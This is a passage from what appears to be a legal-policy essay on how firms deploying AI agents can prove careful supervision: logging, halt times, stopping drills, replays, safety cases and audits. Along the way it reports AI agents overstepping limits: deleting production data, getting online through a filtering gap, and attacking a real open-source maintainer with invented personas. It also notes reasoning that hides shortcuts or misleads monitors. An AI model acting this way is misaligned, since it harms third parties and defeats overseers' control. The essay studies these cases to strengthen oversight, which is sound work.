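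Searching a log has also become cheaper since Bertolini wrote. An AI system could go through a task of 500 actions for less than $2.50, at the price of the cheapest code reviews in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. That makes it easier to find the 61 failed bookings, if the firm can separate one client's records from the rest. But cheaper searches don't answer Bertolini's point about competing interpretations, and the cheap reviewers in that experiment accepted at least half of the wrong code changes. A victim may therefore still need an expert for the entries that matter.

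### Personal data in the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a deletion will contain travellers' names, telephone numbers and perhaps payment details. It will also show how long each reviewer spent on every decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't allow a firm to keep personal data for longer than it needs them, and people can often demand that the firm erase their data. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed to defend a legal claim, but the firm can hardly argue that it will need every booking for that purpose.

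datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. For the booking firm, which the Act wouldn't normally cover, a reasonable schedule might be to keep the full log for six months, then remove the travellers' details and keep the rest until claims expire. If a client reports a loss, the firm should stop deleting anything connected with it.

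Erasing a name would normally break the hash chain. The firm can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate, encrypted store, with a different key for each traveller, and calculating the chain from the encrypted text. Destroying a traveller's key then makes their data unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Because this also destroys evidence, the log should identify each booking by a number that means nothing outside the firm, so that a court can still count the missing bookings.

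### When the provider holds the evidence

Several companies may hold parts of the record. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway would presumably have had the command that deleted the volume, and the maker of Cursor would have had the agent's session. Anthropic would have known exactly which version of the model ran. A deployer may need all of this information to defend itself but have no contractual right to any of it.

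Under the AI Act, a deployer has to keep only the logs it controls and a provider has to keep its own, but neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) requires the provider to share its logs with a deployer whose client is suing. The expert group's claim against the producer covers a producer that failed to build in logging, but not one that logged everything but won't share the logs.

A deployer can record much of the evidence itself. Its software can save each request to the model and each reply, and its databases can record what the agent did there. The deployer can't record changes the provider makes to the model without changing the product's name, or reasoning the provider doesn't release. Before choosing a product, it should ask the provider for notice of such changes, copies of the provider's logs, and a promise to preserve those logs after an incident. IMDA's working group pointed out that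 the stronger party usually dictates such contracts, and a small firm may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

If the evidence is still missing at trial, the deployer should normally bear the consequences under a rule like § 831, because it chose the provider and the client had no say. This is hard on a small firm if no provider offers better terms, but without such a rule any deployer could avoid the burden of proof by leaving its records with someone else.

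### Written reasoning as evidence of why the agent acted

The log may include the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted. Suppose the agent in the sample case had written, "The copy is complete, so the old table is no longer needed." The firm might present this as proof of an honest mistake.

IMDA's group doubted that a model's written reasoning accurately explains its decisions. The model generates this reasoning as it generates any other text, and it is not a direct trace of the process that led to the decision. It may also leave out steps. The group cited Barez and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that written reasoning is not an explanation, and METR, which concluded the same year that it can be highly informative even when it isn't entirely faithful. The group suggested that courts may need more reliable methods, such as examining the model's internal workings, which would make proof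 more complicated. Yao thinks those methods are too immature for courts to rely on in this way.

Courts can often decide a case without knowing the agent's reasons. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused two programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to undo the trades, arguing that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and the minority asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the price. Neither had to ask what the program "knew". The group considers it an open question whether the majority's approach would work for AI agents, which can make choices their programmers never considered.

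In a dispute about supervision, the agent's written reasoning is most useful as evidence of what the firm could have noticed. If the agent had written "61 bookings failed, but I'll delete the table anyway", a monitor that read this should have raised the alarm, whether or not the sentence was the real cause of the deletion. The log must therefore show when the agent wrote its reasoning and whether the monitor received it. An explanation the agent gives afterwards, like the PocketOS "confession", can't show what anyone could have noticed in time.

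Harmless reasoning in the logs supports the firm's case less than alarming reasoning weakens it. OpenAI and Google both found that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts while still taking them. The firm's case would be stronger if other entries supported the reasoning, for example by showing that a faulty tool had reported to the agent that the copy was complete.

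An expert can also test the stated reason by giving the same model the recorded situation with one fact changed. If the agent deleted the table because it thought the copy was complete, it should usually stop when a message clearly states that 61 bookings failed to copy. If it still deletes the table in 90 out of 100 runs, that belief was probably not the reason. The test requires a complete record of the agent's inputs and access to the model version that did the work, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the trial.

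## Proving that someone could stop the agent in time

In the sample log, the old database deleted the bookings one second after the reviewer approved the request. Anyone who noticed the 61 missing bookings after that could only have looked for a backup. A deployer can measure whether its own arrangements let a person or a program step in before the harm happens.

An intervention has four stages. *Detection* ends when a monitor or a person raises an alert, and *decision* ends when someone orders a stop. The *halt* is the time the software takes to carry out the order. *Repair* undoes the damage. The agent keeps working until the halt is complete, so

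actions before the stop = actions per second × (detection + decision + halt, in seconds)

### The arithmetic of a stop

Suppose one of the booking firm's agents starts writing wrong dates into bookings at two a second. The firm's monitor raises an alert after five seconds. An employee needs three minutes to open the alert, understand it and order a stop. The halt takes 35 seconds, the longest delay in the system that OpenAI's *Control Room* describes.

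| Stage | Time | Wrong bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 360 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 70 |
| Total | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 440 |

An instant halt would save 70 bookings. The firm would save 360 if software stopped the agent at the alert and the employee decided only whether it could continue. The monitor's 500 or so weekly false alarms would then each pause an agent. At three minutes per pause, the agents would lose about 25 hours of work a week in total, which a firm that maintains databases can probably tolerate.

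The firm can also directly limit how many actions the agent takes. If software pauses the agent after 50 changes until a person has looked at them, the agent can spoil at most 50 bookings, even if the monitor never raises an alert.

### OpenAI's late stop and its halt system

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and someone at OpenAI acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should have stopped on its own, but it continued until staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

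Detection took 12 of roughly 162 minutes, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. An agent taking two actions a second would complete about 19,400 actions in those 162 minutes. A log showing that someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes would be weak evidence in court, because it wouldn't show when the agent stopped.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a deadline for handling the company's most serious alerts. If the teams on call can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. If it covered the September alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. A written deadline is evidence only of what a firm intended, so a deployer also needs records of how long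 its staff actually took.

OpenAI now uses a central system called Control Room to stop jobs in its research infrastructure. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. A cache of earlier permission checks can delay this by up to 35 seconds, a delay OpenAI is working to remove.

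The refusal happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into their own program (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it, a design engineers call *fail-closed*.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time taken to detect a problem and decide to give the order. The figure is for OpenAI's own research jobs. According to 凤凰网, the services that customers use have separate shutdown mechanisms, and the booking firm could not cite Control Room as evidence about its own agents.

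Another limit is that Control Room stops only the model's output. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files one by one, the script can keep running after the model stops. A deployer also needs to end such processes and revoke the agent's credentials.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider arrangements. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has groups of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break out of its research environment. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, it pages security staff and stops the job. Continual testing suits systems that change every week, but a court would still want the results, including how many attempts succeeded and how long each stop took.

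American politicians have concentrated on shutting down the models themselves. Stan describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order the shutdown of a dangerous system, and a rival bill that would leave that decision to the companies. Experts doubt that a shutdown switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. A deployer has an easier task, since the booking firm can protect its clients by cutting the agent off from their databases, without shutting down its provider's model.

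### Actions that nobody can undo

The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so a halt that takes 35 seconds would have come too late even if someone had ordered it at the start. Even an instant halt might have failed, because a single command deleted the volume. Irreversible actions therefore need an approval gate or another enforced limit before they run.

A firm whose halt was broken might argue that a working one would have come too late anyway. For a deletion like this, that is correct, but it means the firm should have changed the design, as with the manhole frame, instead of relying on a halt.

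Stopping the agent is more useful when the error is a wrong date. If the agent puts wrong dates on 440 bookings, the firm can stop it and restore the right dates from a backup, and the clients may never notice. But a wrong date can be corrected only until the customer arrives at the counter, so the repair has a deadline too. If restoring the database takes two days, it will be too late for customers who collect their cars tomorrow.

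Some irreversible actions can be made reversible. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume. IMDA's working group gives the example of a company that lets agents buy goods, reviews the purchases once a week, and has a contractual right to reverse them within a week. But a purchase made just after one review is almost a week old at the next, which leaves hardly any time to reverse it. Likewise, if an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the 48-hour delay has expired.

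The time before a repair starts can be much longer than the repair. By Crane's account, the outage at PocketOS lasted over 30 hours, and the recovery took no more than half an hour of that. A deployer that depends on another company for its repairs needs a way to reach someone there at the weekend.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because nobody stopped a faulty program for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

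A technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server no longer checked whether a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders to the market. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Knight could have noticed the error before the market opened at 9:30. From about eight o'clock, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

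Knight had no procedure for such an incident once the market was open. Its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have saved some $400 million, though the loss did not build up evenly. The engineers needed time to find the cause, but they didn't need to know the cause to stop the system. A deployer should let its staff stop an agent before they understand what is wrong with it.

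Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Knight's program followed fixed rules, but failing to detect the problem and decide what to do would have been just as expensive with an AI agent.

### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is the EU's rulebook for how investment firms must organise trading by algorithm. Several of its articles deal with intervention:

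| Article | What the firm must do | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Assess and validate its systems every year | Repeat the trials and stopping drills |
| 10 | Test its systems with twice the highest volumes of the past six months | Stop many busy agents at once |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Revoke credentials and cancel waiting actions |
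| 15 | Limit orders before they go out, and disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions | Approval gates and a cap on changes |
| 16 | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event | A monitor with a measured alert time |

The five-second limit applies only to detection. After an alert, the firm must act as soon as possible, but the regulation sets no fixed time limit for the decision. Under Article 16, the European Commission requires monitoring both by the trader in charge of the algorithm and by a risk function that doesn't answer to that trader. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for use outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

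The kill function in Article 12 applies only to unexecuted orders, so it would have cancelled the orders Knight had waiting in the market but not the trades it had already made. This is why the regulation combines it with limits that apply before an order goes out. In recital 11 of the regulation's explanatory introduction, the European Commission says that different types of risk need different types of control.

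Most of this would suit the booking firm, but the five-second alert would work for only some kinds of harm. Disorderly trading shows up in prices, volumes and numbers of messages, which software can compare with fixed limits. Software can recognise a mass deletion just as easily. But a wrong date in a booking looks like a right one, and the harm in the invoice example appeared only after several steps, so a deployer could not keep a promise of five-second alerts for every kind of harm.

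A yearly assessment is also too infrequent for an agent whose model can change overnight. The European Commission partly addresses this in Article 5, which requires firms to have a method for testing a trading system before deploying or substantially updating it. For an AI agent, a new model version should count as a substantial update.

### The technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle

Since 2021 German law has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas if each has a *technical supervisor*. Section 1d of the Road Traffic Act defines this as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating. The supervisor doesn't steer and need not watch the road all the time.

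Section 1e puts much of the burden on the vehicle's equipment. The vehicle must give the supervisor enough warning when it needs to be deactivated or needs approval for an unusual manoeuvre. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, it must put itself into a "state of minimal risk". As worded in the German parliament's *Drucksache 19/29875*, this means that the vehicle stops at the safest possible place, either by itself or on the supervisor's order.

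Under § 1f, the supervisor must deactivate the vehicle as soon as it signals the need, assess any manoeuvre before approving it, and respond to signals about the vehicle's condition. If the vehicle has stopped in the state of minimal risk, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The keeper, who runs the vehicle, must maintain it and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks.

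Section 1g requires the keeper to store data such as the vehicle's position, the times of activation and deactivation, the software version, approved manoeuvres and the delay in the connection. The vehicle must record these data when the supervisor intervenes and in accidents and near misses. The equivalent record for an AI agent would show when the supervisor sent the stop order and when the agent received it.

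The accompanying regulation, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets out more detailed duties for manufacturers, keepers and supervisors. As adopted in 2022, it required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification and a driving licence. An equivalent supervisor at the booking firm would understand databases well enough to know what a sudden stop would do to them.

A sudden stop can cause harm. A car that stops in the fast lane is not safe, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a client's bookings may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. Database software can prevent this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. To stop safely, the agent would undo the unfinished transaction, keep the old database and wait. The firm can also copy the rule on lost connections by giving the agent a permission that expires after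 a minute unless the supervising system renews it.

Whether a victim of a driverless vehicle gets paid seldom depends on the supervisor's care, because the vehicle's keeper is strictly liable and must carry insurance. The supervisor is personally liable only if the victim proves carelessness. German courts will therefore have fewer occasions to decide what a careful technical supervisor does than they had with the drivers and conductors of 1900.

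Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, objects to full checks every 90 days and compulsory test drives for autonomous vehicles as excessive, because modern vehicles constantly diagnose themselves. That may be a fair point about brakes and sensors, but it is a poor reason to give up stopping drills for AI agents, since self-diagnosis can't show whether a person will answer the telephone. OpenAI expected its training run to stop automatically and found out during the incident that it wouldn't.

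### Evidence that the stop works

The booking firm can prove its stopping time with drills. It gives an agent a copy of a client's database, has it begin a harmless task that looks dangerous to the monitor, and waits for someone to stop it. The firm measures the time from the agent's first suspect action to the last action the database records. Timing from the moment someone presses the stop button would leave out detection and decision, which take 185 of the 220 seconds in the example.

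Staff should not know when a drill is coming, and some drills should take place at night and at weekends. The firm should vary what goes wrong. In one drill the agent might have a script already running, in another it might have passed work to other agents, and in a third the firm might switch off the halt system to check that the agent stops when that system is unavailable. After each drill, someone has to check that the agent hasn't restarted, because many systems automatically restart a job that ends unexpectedly.

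A few successful drills are weak evidence that a firm can stop an agent in time. After 20 successes in a row, the firm can be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than about 14% of the time. It would need 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%. These figures assume that the drills resemble real incidents and that nothing important has changed between drills.

The slowest drill is more informative than the average. Nine stops of one minute and one of two and a half hours average about 16 minutes, which is far from any of the actual times. If the firm has run 19 drills under similar conditions, the chance that the next stop takes longer than the slowest so far is one in 20. The firm can then require approval for any action that could do serious damage within that slowest time.

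Backups need their own drills, because a message saying that last night's backup succeeded doesn't prove that anyone can restore it. The firm should restore one to a separate machine, count the bookings, check a sample against the original and record how long this took. It also has to know how much data a restored copy would be missing. If it makes a backup every night, a client could lose nearly a full day of new bookings after a deletion in the evening.

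Finally, the firm needs to show that a named person may stop the agent without asking anyone else. Because that person will sometimes be asleep or on leave, the firm also needs a rota with deputies and a record of test calls. Whoever is on duty needs the means to act, such as a login to the halt system that works from home.

Formal authority to stop an agent does little good if staff are afraid to use it. An employee who stops 40 agents at midday and turns out to be wrong will annoy many clients. If the firm reprimands that employee, the next one may wait for certainty, as Knight's engineers in effect did. A record of a few unnecessary stops, with no penalty for the people who ordered them, is therefore evidence in the firm's favour. If a firm has run agents for two years and nobody has stopped one, it may have been lucky, or its staff may have been afraid to intervene.

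## Assembling and testing a full proof in one case

The firm in the sample log would probably lose in court because its reviewer's screen left out the 61 failed bookings. The proof as a whole is easier to test on a firm that did most things well and still harmed a client.

Suppose client 212 asks the firm to remove duplicate bookings, and the agent proposes to delete 61 of the client's 482 bookings. The firm's software sends every deletion request to a reviewer, and the monitor adds a warning to any request it rates as suspect. The monitor adds no warning to this request. The reviewer spends 20 minutes on the request and approves it.

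The 61 bookings were not duplicates. Several companies had each booked multiple cars under one name, with the driver's name only in a note on each booking. The reviewer assumed the names in the notes were contact persons. The first customers reach the counter at eight on Wednesday. The firm restores the bookings by half past nine, but by then the client has turned away 11 people.

Under § 278, careful supervision would not help the firm against a German client. This example therefore assumes that a rule like § 831 governs the claim and covers both AI agents and this kind of loss. The firm then needs exculpatory proof for both the agent and the reviewer.

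### The firm's file

| Part | Claim | Evidence offered | How an expert would test it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitability** | The agent can tell duplicates from separate bookings | 300 trial clean-ups on copied data; all 40 that involved company bookings were correct | Give the same model new company bookings that the firm has never used | The firm tested another model version, or ignored an earlier mistake of this kind |
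| **Limits** | The agent cannot delete anything without approval | The database permissions on that Tuesday, with records of refused commands | Log in as the agent on a copy of the system and try to delete a booking | The agent could reach a more powerful credential |
| **Human review** | Reviewers recognise wrong deletions and refuse them | The saved screen; refusals in 90 of 100 planted cases | Mix the same request with harmless ones and show them to other reviewers | The planted cases were much easier than real ones, or the queue was too long to read |
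| **AI monitoring** | The monitor warns about most harmful actions | Warnings in 80 of 100 planted cases since the last update | Run the monitor on new cases, and repeatedly on the recorded deletion | The tests are older than the current model |
| **Log** | The record is complete and unaltered | The entries, and the hash codes that an outside service holds | Recalculate the codes and compare the entries with the hosting company's records | A gap at the disputed moment |
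| **Power to intervene** | The firm can restore a client's bookings within two hours | Twelve restore drills, the slowest of which took 1 hour 50 minutes | Order a restore without warning | The drills never restored a whole database, or nobody was on duty at eight |

A court could reasonably accept this file. The trial is its weakest part, since an agent that gets about 7% of such jobs wrong could still get all 40 right. That error rate would be too high for an agent working alone, but here a person looks at every deletion and the firm can undo it.

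The client's expert will also point out that a simple rule, such as never deleting a booking with a note in it, would have prevented the loss. The Swiss court warned about hindsight in its manhole ruling, which helps the firm here, but the firm's position is much worse if a trial or an earlier complaint had already involved company bookings.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the log has a gap because the review software recorded nothing for the half hour when the reviewer was looking at the list. The firm says the screen displayed the notes, and the client doubts it. If the firm has kept the program that drew the screen and the data it used, an expert can reconstruct what the reviewer saw, and the proof still holds. The proof fails if nobody can reconstruct the missing entry. For example, the client might say that it typed "ask us before deleting company bookings" into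 the agent's chat window that afternoon. The firm has the burden of proof and no record to contradict this.

The firm also has to know that it searched all its records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic missed some of its own. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July it reported three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A firm that tells a court its agent had never made this mistake before should expect to be asked how it knows its list of logs is complete.

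In another version of the case, the log is intact, but the provider updated the agent's model a week earlier and the firm didn't retest its monitor. The 80 warnings came from a test of the old system, so the firm can't prove that it took care over the monitor. It can still use the causation defence. An expert can run the old planted cases on the updated system. If the monitor still catches about 80, a retest would have given the firm no reason to change anything, and the firm's proof still holds.

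If the monitor catches only 45, a careful firm would have repaired it, so the expert has to test a repaired monitor on the recorded deletion. Suppose the repaired monitor warns in 70 of 100 runs, and eight in ten reviewers who see the warning refuse the list. Due care would then have prevented the loss about 56% of the time. The firm loses the case, because it has to convince the court that the loss would have happened anyway.

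In the last variation, the firm made a backup every night but never tried to restore one. On Wednesday the restore fails. Staff spend until Friday rebuilding the bookings from payment records, and the client turns away another 19 customers. The firm is liable for those 19 if a practice restore would have exposed the fault.

The first 11 customers are a harder case, because they would have found no booking even if the backup had worked. The client can reply that a careful firm would not have let an agent delete anything until the firm knew it could recover the data. The same dispute arises over the employee with a drinking problem who crashes while sober. The firm would probably pay for all 30 customers under the Bundesgerichtshof's approach, and would pay for 19 under Mayrhofer's.

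Some losses are much larger than a few days of bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. The deletion reportedly erased months of work and kept the show from airing, which suggests that nobody had a usable copy.

### Replaying an incident

Suppose the client's lawyer notices that the firm's prompt never mentioned companies that book several cars under one name. The firm answers that mentioning them would have made no difference. An expert can test this by rerunning the recorded clean-up with a sentence about such companies added to the prompt. If the agent proposes the same 61 deletions in 97 of 100 runs, the firm has strong support for its defence. If it does so in only 60 runs, the defence fails.

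The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a replay of a real incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, with several models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

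If somebody had been harmed and AISI had needed an exculpatory proof, it would have had to explain several omissions. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with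 a simulator supplying the results of its actions.

The attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 statements. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A deployer designing a trial should therefore treat an agent's correct answer about what it may delete as weak evidence of what it will delete.

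The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. This time it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A deployer that raises a causation defence has to specify which precaution it claims would have been useless, because on these results the defence would succeed for one omission and fail for another. If AISI's only fault had been not mentioning that the maintainer was real, the replay would be good evidence that mentioning it would have changed nothing. But the replay counts against AISI if the fault was not forbidding the attack, because the prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

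Some precautions can be judged without a replay. A network that lets agents download tools but blocks messages to strangers would have stopped this attack whatever the model concluded about the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets out the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. If a court applied this principle to deployers, it would seldom accept as a complete defence that the model would have ignored an instruction, because it would then ask why the firm relied on one.

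The choice of model can matter too. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI's task was to test Mythos 5, so it could not have used another model. A firm free to use any of these models would find it hard to argue that the same attack would have happened even if it had chosen carefully. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour.

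### What a replay cannot establish

The result depends heavily on where the replay starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 original runs, or 21%. The replay began after the model had prepared its attack, and without a prohibition the model went ahead every time. Starting that late makes a warning look less useful than it might have been at the beginning, before the model had chosen this route. If a careful firm would have given the warning at the start, the expert should also run the task from the start.

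The replays also differed from what happened in July, even in runs without added statements, because the researchers replaced words such as "persona" in the original summary, which had wrongly described real people as simulated. They put the prohibition in the summary, although such rules normally belong in the prompt, and they never tested it without the 16 statements. Mythos 5 might also have behaved differently if it noticed that a simulator was answering it. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In the invented challenges, that model concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

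A replay also cannot show why the agent acted. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers call their evidence about the causes relatively indirect. It is more useful for a court to know that such reasoning may mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look legitimate.

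People are the hardest part to replay. An expert can show the list of 61 bookings to other reviewers, but they will know that the request is unusual. The expert can also report how often the harm recurs with a given precaution in place, but no number of runs can establish whether the firm owed its client that precaution. The judge still has to decide whether a careful firm would have taken it.

### A safety case instead of a checklist

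A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, explains why the smaller claims together support the main one, and states what could make the argument wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form, although it deals with much larger dangers than lost bookings. Its chapter on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another, which authors usually leave unstated, is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. The chapter also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

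The booking firm's main claim could be that a wrong deletion will rarely harm a client. On the earlier figures, the firm's agents propose 15 harmful deletions a week. If reviewers refuse 90% of them, 1.5 a week get through, or 78 a year. The firm can restore the data within two hours, but only once somebody has noticed the mistake. The file contains no explanation of who would notice, and in this case it was the customers at the counter who did.

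Even if every row of the table were sound, the firm's supervision would still have this gap. The firm could have closed it by sending every client a list of the day's deletions each evening. A strict court might rule for client 212 on this point alone.

The firm could truthfully have ticked "reviewer", "monitor" and "backup" on a checklist. Checklists are good for things that are simply done or not done, such as synchronising clocks, and an outsider can verify them quickly. But they don't show how much depends on each item. The calculation above shows that an untried backup is a serious fault when 78 wrong deletions a year get past the reviewers.

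Critics can object that firms will produce documents without supervising their agents. A safety case doesn't solve this problem, because an AI system can write a fluent one in minutes. Real safeguards can also fail. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recalls that OpenAI had built its Operator agent to ask before making purchases, but in February 2025 it spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A reviewer who checked only the design documents would have approved the agent.

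The proposal in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) has the same weakness. Courts would examine an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, and draw a graph of causes to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. The graph would help in a case with several companies, but examining the architecture would not show whether a backup works if nobody has ever restored it.

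The best answer to the objection is to give most weight to evidence that could have embarrassed the firm and that an outsider can reproduce. The 10 planted cases that reviewers got wrong make the 90 they got right more believable. A firm can still choose easy cases for its tests, so the expert should bring new ones. Even then, the objection still has some force, because a court examines only the firms that somebody sues.

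### Who should examine the evidence

An expert appointed by the court has no stake in the outcome, but arrives after the damage and sees only one incident. The expert also needs access to more than the firm would choose to hand over. METR's initial eight-week agreement to investigate the Claude incidents is a useful model. According to Anthropic, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The booking firm's expert would need to see deletions from other weeks, because the expert can't tell from the recorded afternoon whether the reviewers usually read what they approve.

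In the United States, lay jurors may have to judge the file. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. After incidents like AISI's, it will be harder for a deployer to argue that nobody could have expected such conduct.

Regulators can compel a firm to produce records, and the SEC's account of Knight Capital shows how thorough regulators can be. But no regulator routinely inspects agents that maintain car-rental bookings. Auditors and insurers can examine a firm that runs such agents before anything goes wrong. The insurer has the better incentive, because it has to pay if it misjudges the risk, while the auditor depends on the firm for its fee. The insurer may still raise the premium instead of insisting on better supervision.

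The start-up AIUC combines an audit standard, AIUC-1, with insurance. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies should test agents, just as they crash-test cars. AIUC-1 contains over 50 safeguards in six areas, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. Certification lasts a year, and an outside party tests the agent every quarter. LRQA, which offers audits, describes an examination of policies, controls and technical safeguards, with thousands of simulated attacks each quarter. The examination covers risks including malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads and false statements by the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* adds that BSI audits the customer's own processes and operational controls. All these descriptions come from parties with an interest in the standard's success.

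AIUC-1 would cover a good part of the booking firm's file. It involves thousands of simulated attacks, far more than most firms could run themselves, and the tester doesn't work for the firm. But the agent that deleted client 212's bookings did so because it misread a note, not because anyone attacked it, and a test of its resistance to attackers would probably not have revealed that problem. The results of a quarterly test can also be almost three months old when a provider changes the model. The firm should therefore present a certificate together with its own trials and drills.

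The more legal weight a certificate carries, the more a firm gains by finding a lenient auditor. Haykel discusses an approach that would give certificates a lot of weight by offering firms immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. If auditors only read policies, firms could get that immunity with very little effort. It would be sensible for auditors or insurers to run the regular tests, and for a court expert to repeat the relevant ones after an incident.

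### Whether small deployers can afford the proof

A company with two employees can't commission thousands of simulated attacks, and a rule that only large firms can satisfy would give large firms an unfair advantage. Providers could do some of the work. AiNews reports that ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, claims agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements. In the company's example, an agent that answers property enquiries was certified in four weeks with help from ElevenLabs engineers. This is a seller's account of one success, and the platform's safeguards can't show whether a customer's staff read what they approve.

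Much of the proof takes less work than it seems to, because a small firm usually has less to supervise. Suppose its agent takes 2,000 actions a week, and 10 of them delete client data. Reviewing each of those 10 for three minutes takes half an hour a week. One employee can also plant a false request each week for the other to find. If the other refuses all 52 in a year, the firm can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for such requests is below 6%. A full restore every few months might take an afternoon each time.

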